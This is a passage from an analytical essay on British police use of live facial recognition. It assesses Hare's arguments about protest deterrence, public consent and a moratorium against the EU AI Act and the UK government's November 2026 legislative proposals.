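It is less clear how much this matters for live scanning. Statewatch argues that LFR inverts the presumption of innocence, because police check members of the public against custody images without their agreement. But a live system searches only its watchlist, and an old custody image does not put someone on the watchlist unless police have a current reason to look for them. In a retrospective search, everyone in the database is a possible suspect each time, which is why Choudhury worries that he could be arrested again.

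The prosecution must still prove guilt after either kind of match, but in practice Thompson had to prove who he was, and Choudhury was put in a cell despite his evidence. Image retention is a separate issue from the burden of proof. Deleting old images would have protected Choudhury but not Thompson, whom the software confused with someone police had good reason to look for.

### Staying away from protests

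The effect on protest, the third harm Hare describes, is the hardest to measure because there is no record of the people who stay at home. The best-known British figure comes from a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor. The survey found that 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where police used LFR.

That is a large share, but the question was about events in general, which could mean a concert or a football match, and people do not always do what they tell a pollster. The survey also came before the Met began using the technology operationally. It supports the claim that some people feel deterred, but it can't show how many have missed a protest. A fall in turnout at one march would not show this either, since weather, publicity and the cause also affect attendance.

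People also have few ways to protest without being scanned. Fussey and Murray noticed in the Met trials that police could treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious, even though the person might simply be protecting their privacy. Avoiding the cameras is also harder on a march, which has a fixed route, than on an ordinary shopping street, where there may be another way to go.

The effect on protest was mostly a worry about the future until May 2026, when the Met first used LFR to help police a protest. That month Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, reported that at least one force had discussed using drone cameras to identify people at protests. A watchlist search looks for particular people in a crowd, whereas identifying the protesters themselves would mean recording who attended. Hare's argument is much stronger against the second use, which police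 have discussed but are not known to have adopted.

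## Public consent and the call for a moratorium

Staying away from a march is one of the few ways to refuse a scan, because police do not ask the people in front of the camera for permission. Hare's 2024 article in *Computer Weekly* makes much of this lack of consent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Britain has policing by consent, the doctrine that police authority rests on the general approval of the public.
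2. The public has never consented to LFR, and its elected representatives have never voted on it.
3. Trust in the police is already fragile, especially in the Met, and using LFR without a clear legal basis undermines it further.
4. The government should therefore halt LFR until Parliament passes a law to permit and regulate it.

The first three points show at most that Parliament ought to vote. The case for a moratorium also depends on a step Hare leaves out, that carrying on without a vote does more harm than stopping would. The police, the Home Office and some academics think it does not.

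### Whose consent

Hare uses "consent" in two senses. Her point about Parliament concerns collective consent, which the public gives through elections and laws. But she also complains that police use LFR "without our consent and often without our knowledge", which refers to the individual consent of each person who walks past.

Under the government's 2012 definition, policing by consent refers to the common consent of the public, which no individual can withdraw. Otherwise, anyone on a watchlist would opt out. The objection that individuals have not consented is a complaint about privacy, and human-rights law requires police to justify the intrusion but not to obtain the person's agreement.

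Hare is right that Parliament has never voted on LFR as such. But it has not passed an Act devoted to number-plate cameras or police body-worn video either, and the doctrine of collective consent has never required a vote on each new tool. Hare therefore needs a reason to treat LFR differently, and her view that biometric data is a special case gives her one. This makes her consent argument depend on her privacy argument.

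Opinion polls are a bigger problem for the second premise. In the 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, in which many young people said they would avoid events with LFR, 57% of respondents thought police use of it was acceptable, and 83% thought so when it was used to find serious offenders. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in November 2026 that people "by and large" support the technology, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) explains that the government had also drawn on a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

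When the Home Office announced its plans that month, it cited "strong support" in its public consultation. This is weaker evidence because people choose whether to answer a consultation. This one drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, and the department did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

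Hare's claim that the public never consented looks wrong if consent means that most people approve, but she is right if it means that people's representatives have agreed to the rules. A poll can't replace their vote. Someone who tells a pollster that police should catch serious offenders has not agreed to a watchlist of 15,000 names. A majority can also approve of a system whose errors fall mostly on a minority. The Home Office itself concluded that the public supports a specific law, which strengthens Hare's case for legislation but not the case for a moratorium.

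For the third premise, Hare relies on Louise Casey's 2023 review of the Met, which found institutional racism, misogyny and homophobia. Hare quotes Casey's warning that the force could no longer take Londoners' permission for granted. London City Hall's *Benali Hamdache AM calls for the Metropolitan Police to be broken up* (2026) contains a Green politician's response to the Fairfield Review, which found all three problems still present three years later.

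Casey was writing about one force, but Hare wants a halt across England and Wales. People can also distrust the Met and still want it to find rapists. Low trust is a good reason to have someone outside the force approve its deployments, but that would not require police to stop using LFR.

### A halt, a ban or a law with limits

A moratorium lasts until a stated condition is met, in this case the passing of a law, while a permanent ban has no end condition. A statute could also permit some uses without any halt. Each of these positions has supporters among British critics of LFR.

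Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* comes closest to proposing a ban. The group wants broad prohibitions on public and private use, with exceptions only for law enforcement and only with an independent body's approval. Liberty wants a statute with a closed list of purposes and independent authorisation. The law reform charity JUSTICE asked ministers to pause the roll-out of 40 new vans until they had settled the consultation, which would have stopped the growth of LFR but not its existing use.

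Hare would stop all live use until Parliament legislates. Her article doesn't rule out a permissive law, so an Act that allowed most of what the Met does now could meet her demand.

Others had called for a halt before Hare's 2024 article. In 2019 the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a moratorium until Parliament legislated. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, sought a private member's bill for the same purpose. In 2022 the barrister Matthew Ryder, in a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, recommended suspending live facial recognition until binding rules covered it. In October 2023 a group of MPs and peers called for an "immediate stop".

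In January 2024, Baroness Hamwee, chair of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, called Britain "an outlier as a democratic state" for the speed at which it was applying the technology. Hare lists the committee first among those whose warnings were ignored, but the words she quotes from Hamwee criticise poor regulation and oversight and do not call for police to stop using the technology.

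Hare is much firmer in these articles than in *Technology Is Not Neutral*. In the book, she applies six branches of philosophy, including ethics and political philosophy, to facial recognition and asks where to draw the line. She deliberately leaves that question unanswered, offering instead a way to think about how to draw the line, who draws it and who decides when someone has crossed it. Sophie Taylor, who had worked as a digital ethics consultant, reviewed the book for the London School of Economics. She found this position "pragmatic and nuanced" but thought it might leave readers unsure how to make decisions in practice. She also thought it overlooked the existing power relations that determine who gets to answer such questions.

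The book and the articles are easier to reconcile than they look, because Hare can call for a moratorium without deciding which uses are acceptable. She only has to hold that Parliament should decide and that police should wait until it has. But Taylor's first criticism also applies to the articles, because they don't list the uses a good law would permit. The closest they come is Hare's praise for the European Union.

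### The European comparison

Hare wrote in March 2024 that the EU "has largely banned" police use of LFR, which made the British position embarrassing. No ban was in force at the time. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, came into force that August, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers real-time identification by police in places open to the public, with three exceptions:

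- searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Hare gives examples of the first two but not the third. The third matters most because British police mainly use LFR to find suspects and people wanted by the courts. Some of the arrests in Croydon were for rape and kidnap, and a European force could in principle use LFR to look for the same people, but it could not add everyone wanted on a warrant to its watchlist, as the Met can.

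EU law is stricter than Hare describes in one respect. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and until it does, the ban there is complete. Police also need approval for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority (Hare mentions only a judge). In an urgent case they may start without approval, but Liberty points out that they must apply for it within 24 hours and stop if it is refused.

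Hare is less accurate about retrospective searches, which she writes also need a judge's approval. Under the Act, an administrative authority can approve them instead, up to 48 hours after the search, and police need no approval for a first identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. They probably wouldn't need it to run a CCTV still of an unknown burglar through a database, which is how police came to arrest Alvi Choudhury. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2027.

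Hare is right that the Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. The Act is a useful model for Parliament because it shows that a law can name the permitted purposes and take the final decision away from the police. It is less useful as an argument for a moratorium, because the EU chose permanent limits with exceptions.

### The case against stopping

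The Home Office's main argument is that LFR takes dangerous people off the streets. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching" in the Home Office announcement. She credited it with thousands of arrests. But that total seems to include arrests from retrospective searches, which a moratorium on LFR would not affect.

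Even so, a halt would do some harm. The Met made 1,010 arrests using live facial recognition in 2025, about 84 a month. Police would have caught some of these people anyway, so a halt would lose fewer arrests than that, though the totals alone can't show how many fewer. Some of the harm would fall on the victims of people the cameras would have found. Hare does not weigh this in her article.

The drawbacks of a moratorium also depend on how fast Parliament legislates. If ministers had stopped LFR when the Commons committee asked them to in 2019, the halt would now be in its eighth year. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that ministers had little reason to hurry while police could keep using LFR without a law.

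Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, instead favours an incremental approach, in which police use the technology under existing law and lawmakers tighten the rules as problems appear. In this view, a halt would have denied police the experience needed for good regulation. In a response to the government's consultation, Gikay (2026) recommended an independent body to set and enforce standards, a single place for complaints and redress, and stricter authorisation for riskier searches of non-police databases.

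This point has some merit. The Court of Appeal found the gaps in South Wales Police's rules because the force had applied those rules on real streets, and the Essex researchers stood next to officers and learned how they react to alerts. Both would have been hard to find out in a laboratory.

Critics answer that police have been poor at learning from their trials. In December 2025, the Law Gazette reported that researchers at the University of Birmingham and Guanghua Law School had described British and European police testing of LFR as a "Wild West" without rigorous oversight. One of them, Karen Yeung, said earlier trials had not produced clear evidence of operational benefits, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*.

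Much of the best evidence on accuracy comes from controlled tests, such as the one with 188 actors in Chelmsford, and a moratorium could still allow such tests. Gikay's argument therefore supports the need for some police trials more strongly than the need to scan millions of faces a year.

Campaigners also worry that use will become too widespread to reverse before Parliament votes. Big Brother Watch said that if the government took its own consultation seriously, it would stop police using LFR until the outcome was known. It objected that the government had instead just funded a major expansion. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) argued more mildly in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* that the public needed assurance that wider use was not a foregone conclusion.

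In July 2026, Lord Foster of Bath, who now chairs the Lords committee, asked Mahmood why she had allowed police to move from vans to fixed cameras without a statute if one mattered so much. Mahmood replied that LFR already had a legal basis and that the new law was needed to make its use consistent across 43 forces, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. Her answer was fair on legality, since the High Court had ruled for the Met three months earlier, but it did not explain why the expansion could not wait.

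Scotland's government confirmed in June 2026 that it intends to make sure police use is lawful before any deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). This is the order Hare asks for. Waiting is easier for a country that has not started, because its police do not have to give up a tool they already use.

### The proposals of November 2026

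The government published its response to the consultation on 4 November 2026 and plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. It has accepted much of what Hare asked for in 2024, but not the moratorium.

| Point | Hare's position in 2024 | Government's plan in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | An Act to permit and regulate LFR | A statutory framework with specific powers and obligations |
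| Independent oversight | Quotes Hamwee that present oversight is inadequate | A single new body that can seek court injunctions |
| Authorisation | Cites the EU's requirement for a judge's approval | No rule in the Home Office announcement |
| Limits on use | Cites the EU's narrow exceptions | Use must be "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Pause until the law passes | Yes | None announced |

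The new oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. It could not by itself ban a force from using LFR, but the Home Office says that in extreme cases the body could pursue enforcement that might end in a court injunction. That would still be stronger than the present camera code.

Who should authorise deployments is less settled. At present a police superintendent can approve one. In a Lords exchange on 1 July, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026), a peer called this inadequate and said she wanted a separate regime for counterterrorism. The minister promised proposals. The consultation had asked whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. If the bill leaves the decision with the police, it will fall well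 short of the European system.

Under the proposed limit, police may deploy LFR only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". This condition is easy to meet, because in a city of about nine million people, someone wanted by the police could be almost anywhere. The wording sounds like the link between watchlist and place that the Court of Appeal expected in Bridges, and that the Met's policy does not always require, but it would restrict police much less than "likely to be present" would.

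The announcement also set no minimum level of offence. TechRadar reported that Jones said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine, but this leaves a wide gap between that and the EU's four-year threshold.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He said LFR was intrusive and conflicted directly with rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly, but thought clear legislation could reduce the risks while letting police use it. He had also seen forces deploy LFR differently, which national standards might correct.

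Webster's main criticism was the lack of detail. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He also asked which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which in a code of practice. This last question may matter most to Hare's argument, because ministers can usually revise a code with less scrutiny than Parliament gives a bill. The limits on watchlists and locations matter most to people walking past, and if they are only in the code, Parliament's vote on LFR will not have covered them.

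Meanwhile, the use of LFR continues to spread. The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of vans, and in October it set rules for immigration officers to use LFR as well (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*).

The government included the legislation in the King's Speech, its programme for Parliament, in May 2026, but ministers had still not introduced the bill when Webster made his statement. On 25 November the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is asking, among other things, what governance would keep police use proportionate and maintain public confidence. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027.
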